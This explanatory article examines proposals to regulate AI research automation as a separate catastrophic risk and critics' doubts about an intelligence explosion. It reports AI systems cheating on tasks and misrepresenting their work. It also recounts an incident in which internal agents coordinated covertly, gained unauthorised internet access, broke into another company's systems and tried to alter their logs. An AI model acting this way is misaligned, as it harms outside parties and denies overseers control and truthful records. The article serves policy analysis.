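# Objections to regulating AI research automation as a separate catastrophic risk

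## What the proposals would regulate, and why their supporters want it

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. It is most advanced at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and outsiders cannot see most of it. A growing number of researchers and lawmakers argue that governments should treat it as a separate catastrophic risk. Critics dispute the danger, the proposed remedy, or both.

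California, New York, Illinois and the European Union already have laws on advanced AI. These laws deal mainly with the harm a particular model could do, such as by helping someone build a weapon. The newer proposals concern the use of one model to help produce the next, and how fast that process might become.

### How AI takes part in building AI

A new model starts with an idea, such as a change to the training data or to the way the model learns from its errors. Engineers code the idea and try it in a small experiment, because a full-scale test would cost too much. If it works and researchers expect the gain to hold at a larger scale, the company commits compute (the computing power used to train models, run them and carry out experiments) to a training run. For the most advanced models, this run can last three months or more. Staff then test what the model can do and whether it is safe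 to use, and the results give them ideas for the next round.

AI systems now have some part in all of these steps. Coding is the most automated. According to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the AI share of approved code at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI systems sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. The best systems complete research tasks that take an expert hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023. OpenAI uses agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in training and evaluating its future models. One automated pipeline has completed a small version of almost the whole cycle. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed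 peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be looser than in the main programme.

People still do much of the work. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Humans were more closely involved in the remaining three-quarters or so. Chan and colleagues also report that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. These shares also don't measure how much faster research as a whole is going, since a company can automate nearly all of its coding and still wait months for a training run.

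### Automation, self-improvement and explosion

People debating AI research automation often end up debating recursive self-improvement (RSI) or an intelligence explosion. A law could target any of the three, and its scope would depend heavily on which one it targeted.

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build better successors, which do the same in turn, with little human input. A company whose staff set the research agenda while agents write all the code has automated much of its research, but the process still depends on people. California's recent policy recommendations use the term more strictly. They describe RSI as a scenario in which a model can design its own successor with no human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

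An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. RSI may or may not lead to one. If each generation of AI researchers finds the next improvement harder to reach than the last, RSI could continue while progress slows down. Economists describe this using the returns to research effort, or r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If AI did all the research and nothing else stood in the way, progress would accelerate if r were above 1 and fade if r were below 1. Existing estimates of r are open to dispute.

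AI research automation is easier to write a rule for than RSI or an intelligence explosion, because it is already happening and an inspector could in principle measure it. A rule on RSI would require someone to decide how little human input qualifies as RSI. An intelligence explosion is a forecast, and Chan and colleagues concede that even a precise working definition is a task for future research.

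### What current law covers

California acted first with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect in 2026, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on those that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

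SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not list speeding up AI research as a separate risk.

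Only some of the act's duties apply to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of its own AI models inside the company. A developer must publish a report on a new model when it deploys the model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company requires no public report. However, a large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. It must review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

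Kwon and Casper (2026) identify gaps in these provisions in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. The act does not define "extensively". The state receives summaries without the evaluation data behind them and has no independent way to check them. A model inside a company can also change from week to week as staff retrain it and connect it to other systems, but the reporting schedule suits something closer to a finished product. In September 2026 Newsom signed another law that creates a scheme for certifying independent verification organisations, which may eventually provide some of the missing checks.

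Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text closely follows California's law on internal use. Large developers will have to send the regulator summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another agreed schedule, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois has since enacted a third law, S.B. 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, finds that it goes further than the other two by requiring third-party evaluation. The state bills CSIS compares list similar risks: weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes with little human control, cyberattacks and, in most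 of them, loss of control.

The European Union comes closest to naming AI research automation in its rules. Its AI Act has imposed duties on general-purpose models since August 2025, and a Code of Practice sets out how the companies that sign it can comply. The Code lists the capability to automate AI research and development as a source of systemic risk. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act applies to a model that stays inside the company, and sets out the arguments on both sides. For coverage, the Act applies to companies that put AI systems "into service", which a company can do for its own use. Against it, the Act exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper read the scientific exemption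 narrowly, but a model whose only job is to do AI research still comes very close to fitting it.

No US federal statute fills these gaps. As Kwon and Casper read it, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from September 2025, would apply only once a company releases a system. The Trump administration has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and in June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

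### What a separate category would add

A company might use a model only internally, and only to improve its training code. The model wouldn't give anyone a weapon or attack a network, and it wouldn't evade anyone's control as long as it followed instructions. Under SB 53, its developer could assess it honestly, find no catastrophic risk and have little to report, even if the model had doubled the speed of research. The harm supporters fear would come later, from successors that arrive faster than anyone can test them.

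A separate category would give AI research automation its own definition and duties, which would apply to the activity inside the company. A statute could require developers to report how much of their research is done by AI. It could also include a trigger, which is a measurable condition set in advance that brings a legal duty into force when it is met. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting rules either do not adequately cover the use of AI in internal research or do not specify which indicators companies should report.

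The addition is narrower than the phrase "separate category" may suggest. A research model that deceived its overseers or tampered with its successor would arguably fall under SB 53 already, as a case of evading control. A legislature could also close part of the gap without a new category, by defining "extensively" or widening the meaning of "deploy". Even with those changes, general rules on model risk would include no measure of how quickly capabilities are growing or how much of that growth comes from AI doing the research.

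### The range of proposals

The mildest proposals would only gather information. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposes that Congress set up a joint select committee in *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*. Chan and colleagues would have governments consider standard reports from companies. These could cover the fraction of research contributions that AI produces, the pace of gains in algorithmic efficiency, and how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They could also cover how a company decides to expand internal use of a research system, and any incidents involving one.

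A stricter proposal is inspection, either by independent evaluators before a company uses a system internally or by auditors permanently based inside the company. Chan and colleagues cite two American precedents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. Security rules could also require some automated research to run on networks with no outside connection, so that the model's trained parameters could not leak and the model could not act outside the network. Data centres could need a procedure for pausing particular research workloads.

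Stronger measures would make research conditional on permission or on safety. The idea of licensing predates the present debate. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful frontier models in 2023, according to CSIS. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requirements for continued development, such as robust monitoring of automated research, and limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, though they do not call this a licence.

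California's recommendations of November 2026 go about as far as any official document has. They would let the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, and they would require independent testing throughout training and deployment. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, contained a version of the shutdown provision, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and CSIS found in mid-2026 that none of the newer state bills had kept the provision. The recommendations are not law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January. Wolffe (2026) reported on 2 December, in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, that Newsom plans an executive order that would let state agencies put new AI rules into effect faster once they pass.

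Beyond caps, some proposals would slow the whole field or stop part of it. In September 2026, the sponsors of the three state laws called on frontier developers to set up a pacing agreement at once, which the companies would negotiate jointly and third parties could verify. The sponsors said that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that such an agreement would not replace legislation (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). A statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, goes furthest. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely, as well as strong public support. Over 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it. The prohibition applies to a level of capability,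 so it would restrict research automation only where that research led to superintelligence.

CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills failed while those that mirrored existing industry practice passed, and none of the state laws enacted so far licenses or caps AI research.

### The supporters' case

Chan and colleagues (September 2026) make the fullest case for the proposals. Chan's co-authors include the academic AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at the companies concerned, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

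The supporters' argument begins with a feedback loop in which AI systems, as they get better and faster at research, add to the effective research workforce and so help produce even better systems. Better chips have long helped engineers design better chips in a similar loop, but this one might differ in how much of the work AI would do. Each software advance would speed up a growing part of the research process, and perhaps eventually all of it. A company can also put an improved model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

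Chan and colleagues roughly estimate how large an automated research workforce could become. OpenAI alone has enough computing capacity to generate about 10^13 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error in each direction. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers.

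The figure depends on AI systems reaching expert level while costing no more to run than today's, and it measures the number of workers rather than their discoveries. Twenty million researchers would duplicate one another's efforts and compete for the same compute to run their experiments. Chan and colleagues accept this, and they list frictions that could hold back the loop, including diminishing returns, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that inherently take time. They judge that the evidence, though preliminary and mixed, suggests the loop could overcome these frictions.

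Supporters of the proposals expect that if automation sped up AI research, the danger would grow in three ways. One is that AI capabilities would advance faster than society could adapt. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Where defence depends on slow physical work and attack does not, faster progress on both sides still favours attack.

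Another concern is that humans would lose oversight of the research. People who no longer do the work lose the chance to notice faults in it, and in time the skill to do so. A misaligned system, one that behaves in ways its developers did not intend, could then corrupt the training of its successors or escape its confines. Chan and colleagues point to an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. About 1,200 of its internal agents, meant to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from each other, coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own models during internal use. However, it does not show acceleration, and it happened during a test rather than while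 the agents were building a successor.

The remaining danger is political. States, companies and branches of government can check one another only while none of them can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A state that turned a small lead in military research into a decisive one could upset that balance, and rivals that saw this coming might strike early. Inside a country, automating state functions could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be autocrat needs.

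Chan and colleagues therefore set three priorities for governments: finding out how AI companies are automating research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society for its effects. The reports, audits and limits described above serve the first two aims. Preparation includes emergency plans, legal safeguards on governments' own use of AI, and medical countermeasures against biological attack. International steps, such as sharing information about incidents and negotiating agreements that each side can verify, would lower the risk of conflict. Since an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary lawmaking, governments would have to set up these measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

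In the same paper, Chan and colleagues acknowledge that productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would need, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. The consequences are also uncertain. AI might become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time, and even a generally superhuman system would have to wait for laboratory experiments and supply chains. AI could also speed up safety research. A needless slowdown would delay medical cures and other benefits, and a badly designed power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Chan and colleagues conclude that the possibility of an explosion deserves urgent preparation because the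 stakes are high, which is a weaker claim than that an explosion is likely.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Two months earlier, on 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers had taken a similar position in an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", published a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures that day, and the total later passed 1,300. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies.

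The signatories warned of a real risk that AI capabilities would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the methods and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

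They did not ask anyone to slow down at that point, and they did not propose a statute, a definition of AI research automation or a threshold at which pacing should begin. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports the letter, thinks this restraint was deliberate because it let people sign while disagreeing about how grave the danger is and whether the time to act has come (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, wrote that he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that it would be negligent to have no plan for one. His colleague Jason Wolfe went further in a separate comment and called for stronger domestic transparency about frontier training and internal deployment, which is close to the reporting duties that Chan and colleagues later set out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research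 Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the wording was far too soft.

The letter shows that concern about research automation reaches the top of the companies doing it, but not how common that concern is among their staff. Mowshowitz quotes a tally, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that puts the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. The letter also left open who should act first. The employees appealed to the government because their companies could not slow down alone. Government was too slow for the state legislators, who appealed to the companies five weeks later.

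Critics of a separate category raise four main objections. They argue that an intelligence explosion is unproven and that a new branch of law should not rest on conjecture. They say any definition broad enough to cover AI research automation would also cover ordinary programming tools and open research. They also argue that warnings about self-improving AI flatter the companies that issue them and may lead to rules that entrench those companies. Finally, they object that government scrutiny of a company's internal research, before any product exists, would intrude on scientific freedom and put trade secrets at risk.

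## The objection that an intelligence explosion is unproven

The worst dangers in the supporters' case depend on a forecast that automated research would keep speeding itself up. Critics say that nobody has shown this will happen. Some doubt that AI is speeding up research much. Others accept that it is but expect the gains to level off.

### Good's argument and its gap

The forecast goes back to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

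Later writers tried to specify what the process would involve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, described a "seed AI" that would get better at improving itself as well as at particular tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a theoretical "Gödel machine", which could rewrite any part of its own code once it had proved the change was beneficial, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026).

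AI companies improve their models through people, agents, automated tests and data centres working together, not through a single program that rewrites itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says this process can still be recursive if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing a growing share of the work doesn't show that this is happening. Neither does a better component, since it may leave the system's overall research ability unchanged.

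Good's argument is also incomplete. It gives a reason to think that a machine better than people at everything could design a better machine, but it doesn't establish how much better that machine would be or how long the design would take. If each improvement were smaller and took longer than the last, all his premises could hold without an explosion. Most of the modern dispute is about the size and speed of these improvements.

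### Faster coding and faster research

Sceptics begin by distinguishing coding from research. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reported how much of the company's code Claude was writing and warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control. In a June 2026 response, *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this to some degree a "bait and switch". He wrote that Anthropic had raised the alarm about systems that build their own successors but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He thinks that reaching general intelligence will take new ideas as well as better code. He also granted that the progress was real and that the essay's argument for slowing AI research deserved consideration.

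Anthropic had conceded much of this. The AI newsletter The Batch reported in *RSI Is the New AGI* that the essay set out three possible futures. In the one Anthropic judged most likely, AI-aided engineering accelerated while people kept control of model research. According to Tom's Hardware, the company also called lines of code a poor proxy for output. It did not say how much recent progress came from the feedback loop and how much from compute, data and human researchers. Marcus was therefore right about what the June figures could show. Supporters can reply that the evidence has since become stronger, because by August AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision.

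Part of the disagreement is about what "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) means. Two economists at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in a research note (METR, 2026) that some writers apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for growth with no human involvement. Marcus applies it to a coding tool that people find useful, and so counts RSI as achieved. The economists stopped using RSI as a technical term and instead ask whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs.

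Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, quantifies the gap between coding and research. If a share p of a job runs s times faster, the whole job runs 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI speeds up 80 of them tenfold. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI sped up the same 80 days a hundredfold, the project would run only 4.8 times faster, and even if that work took no time, the project would run only 5 times faster.

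The share in this formula is the share of the project's time, not of its code. If coding took 30 of the 100 days, doing all of it instantly would make the project only about 1.4 times as fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for the view that AI is a "normal technology", rely on this law in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They write that if many bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts of research that suit AI would speed up the whole only slightly.

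Supporters answer that the share of work AI speeds up will keep growing. If AI made 95% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole would go 6.9 times faster. If it made 99% of the work a hundred times faster, the whole would go about 50 times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle produce an explosion, even though some tasks are hard to automate. They have no data on how much those tasks would slow the rest. Even a 3.6-fold speed-up would fit two years of progress into less than seven months, whether or not it led to anything faster.

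### When research speeds itself up

A single jump in speed is different from a process that keeps accelerating. To find out when the second would happen, Chan and colleagues borrow a standard economic model of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

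If AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour, E, is then proportional to efficiency, A, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A only if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so the threshold for acceleration is r = 1.

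In the simplest case, parallel work causes no loss, so λ = 1 and β = 1/r. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That factor is about 0.89 at r = 1.2 and about 1.19 at r = 0.8. Chan and colleagues take 4.5 months as the current doubling time. If the first doubling takes that long, the eleventh would take about six weeks at r = 1.2 and more than two years at r = 0.8.

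A modest difference in r therefore separates an explosion from a slowdown, so a useful estimate must be precise. The model also fails if run for long enough. At r = 1.2, the shrinking doubling times add up to about three and a half years, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before that, so even an r well above 1 today could produce only a short burst.

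### The estimates of r

Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Ho and Whitfill, who published them through the research group Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill examined computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. They used the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast training had become more efficient.

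The central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. For language models, the 90% credible interval was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields started below it, at 0.73 and 0.38, so the data for those fields are compatible with a feedback loop that fades.

Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates and calculated that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed constant and nothing else slowed progress. This calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of research. That assumption is generous and fits poorly with their own warning that researchers duplicate one another's efforts. With the same r and a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, so the value of r determines whether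 progress accelerates but doesn't settle how soon.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that arrive from another. Language models, for instance, commonly use "residual connections", which owe a lot to work in computer vision. They had only an average rate of improvement for output, so they had to assume that software had progressed at a constant pace. The underlying model was built for whole economies, where research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply them many times over within a few years.

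Some of the errors probably make r look too high. The data come from years in which compute grew very quickly, and some apparent gains in software only help at large scale, so part of the apparent software progress may be due to more compute. Other errors make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and they treat a more capable AI researcher as merely equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

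Ho and Whitfill's second method uses OpenAI's computing budget and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025 to estimate growth rates, which imply an r close to 1. Their most important adjustment concerns compute, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of what AI companies spend on research. If compute also supplies two-thirds of the research input, and automation increases labour while the stock of chips stays the same, the effective r is a third of the estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 then falls to 0.4 to 0.63, and the loop fades in all three fields.

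### Compute, data and waiting time

Whether that adjustment is correct depends on how far AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, point out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. A company with a fixed number of chips could therefore run more and more experiments as its software improved.

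This reply works if small experiments are informative enough. But researchers may need experiments that grow along with frontier models to learn what works at the frontier. If so, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the models in the same proportion, and the company can run no more useful experiments than before. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that in this case the limited data available would rule out a software-driven explosion. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and might learn to do it better, but Chan and colleagues say that settling the question will take more data.

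A compute bottleneck could also stop the acceleration quite late. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a formula in which labour and compute can only partly replace each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress at most about thirtyfold. A company that reached that limit would make a year's progress in 12 days, so progress can hit a bottleneck and still meet the definition of an intelligence explosion.

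Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company MechanizeWork, has named data and compute as the obstacles to recursive self-improvement. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided the shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from automatic checks of the answers. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an agent can change a training program and measure what happens. It suits biology much less, because results come from slow and expensive laboratory work. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce systems that are very good at improving AI but much less capable at other things.

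Training time could also limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. If every new generation needs a three-month training run, a company can complete at most four successive generations a year, however many AI researchers it has. It could avoid this limit by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of capability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either approach could help.

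The METR economists considered most of these bottlenecks and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This answers the claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible, but it is consistent with the claim that one is unproven.

### Too many researchers at once

The objection's best-known name comes from *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. He wrote that recursive self-improvement requires a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all of these conditions. He also expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

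Much of the friction Lambert describes comes from coordination. A researcher gains a great deal by moving from writing code by hand to directing three or four agents. Some people can get more out of thirty or forty, but very few could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem before long, partly because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. He also thinks agents are best at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Frontier experiments are also so expensive that people inside the company will keep arguing over who gets the chips.

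*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds the coordination problem to the growth model as a separate term. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let more engineers work usefully at the same time. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology".

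The outcome of automation then depends on how quickly these tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the usual result holds and an r above 1 leads to an explosion. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. He notes that researchers have barely studied how quickly the tools improve.

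Unlike Lambert, however, Trammell expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually. He thinks AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Developers could also learn to make them think in more varied ways.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who considers a rapid explosion likely, answered Lambert in a comment at Interconnects by restating the core argument of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025. It is at least plausible that AI will fully automate research engineering within a few years. After that, human researchers without AI assistance might need about five more years to build systems that could do all of AI research, but they should need less time because they would have AI engineers to help them. At the 3.6-fold speed-up calculated above, five years would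 become less than a year and a half.

Lambert would dispute the five years. He sees a clear path to automating engineering and routine experiments, but no comparable path to the discoveries that lead to a new kind of AI. He still expects "momentous, socially destabilizing changes" from AI within a few years.

### The signal that replaces human judgment

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) builds his case on the need for somebody or something to decide whether a change is an improvement. He attributes many recent gains in coding and mathematics to a training method that rewards a model when a program can confirm that its answer is right. These gains, in his view, do not show that models are improving at the other things they would need in order to improve themselves. He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed in front of its own speaker, where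 each pass amplifies the distortion. He adds that a self-improving system needs variety, but many copies of one model working together would tend to converge on the same ideas.

Salvaggio quotes a sentence from *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, in which Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment". They ranked these signals by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. The methods with the strongest demonstrated improvement generally used signals near the top. Nearly all the papers studied systems that improve against a fixed outside standard. Very few studied systems that also revise the standard, which Chen and colleagues call open-ended recursive self-improvement. The survey could cover only published work, so it may miss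 the most advanced systems inside AI companies.

Supporters can reply that AI research is not a closed loop in Salvaggio's sense, because experiments give results that the model did not invent. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), a firmly sceptical paper, makes a similar distinction. The problem it describes arises when a family of models produces its own training targets, evidence and evaluations with no independent check on whether they are correct. Removing people does not by itself cause this. For example, a program that learns a game by playing against itself needs no human examples, but the rules still provide an independent check by determining who won.

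Choosing which experiments to run is a harder problem. Chen and colleagues treat it as separate from checking results, and no proof checker or test score can show whether a question was worth asking. Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view after a small test in which agents failed at open-ended research. They expect rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, including in making AI systems cheaper and faster to run, but they do not expect this to lead to broad RSI. They add that future bottlenecks may be invisible now because no one has run into them yet. For example, few people saw how much energy infrastructure would matter until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

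Their concession about efficiency matters more than it seems to, because efficiency drives the loop in the growth model: cheaper AI researchers mean more AI researchers. Agents that were good only at making models cheaper to run could therefore enlarge their own workforce very quickly. That workforce would make progress only if its size could make up for its poor judgment. Chan and colleagues doubt that it always could, and write that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Narayanan and Kapoor call their findings tentative and allow that more targeted training could overcome the agents' weaknesses. They expect dramatic gains if the remaining bottlenecks turn out to be easy to fix.

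### What researchers told interviewers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier developers, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

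Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. But in 16 interviews people doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, most often a shortage of compute (11 interviews). Since 20 and 16 add up to 11 more than 25, at least 11 people must have regarded automation as a severe risk while doubting that it would cause an explosion. They could hold both views because not all the worries about automation depended on an explosion. In 18 interviews people said that automated research would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

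The interviewed researchers at frontier developers mostly saw a clear path to automating their work, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the difference, people at the companies said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out to be wrong, while sceptics said that companies dependent on investors have reason to exaggerate. One doctoral student said that academics who raise the subject risk looking like crackpots. The interviewees were split on "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments, but almost all of them favoured more transparency.

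These figures describe 25 people and cannot represent the profession. Field and colleagues found seven of them by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", and another ten through professional contacts and recommendations, including contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who already took the subject seriously were therefore more likely to be included. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI model sorted many of the answers into categories. The interviews took place before the 2026 figures on automated work at Anthropic came out, and some participants may have changed their minds since.

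### Which rules need an explosion

The proposals rest on different premises, so a critic who wins the argument about r has not defeated all of them. The case for making companies report how much of their research AI does depends only on the amount being substantial and outsiders being unable to see it. Reporting would also produce evidence on the objection, since estimating r properly requires spending figures that only the companies have.

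The case for oversight rules doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion either. Even if r is 0.8 and each improvement takes longer than the last, people could lose the skill to check automated work, and a misaligned system could plant a flaw in a successor that took two years to build. Chan and colleagues report that recent systems have become harder to oversee and that no one has yet found a reliable way to use AI to oversee them. Slower progress would give people more time to discover a flaw, so oversight would be less urgent, but there would still be reason to monitor automated research and to audit a system before a company uses it internally.

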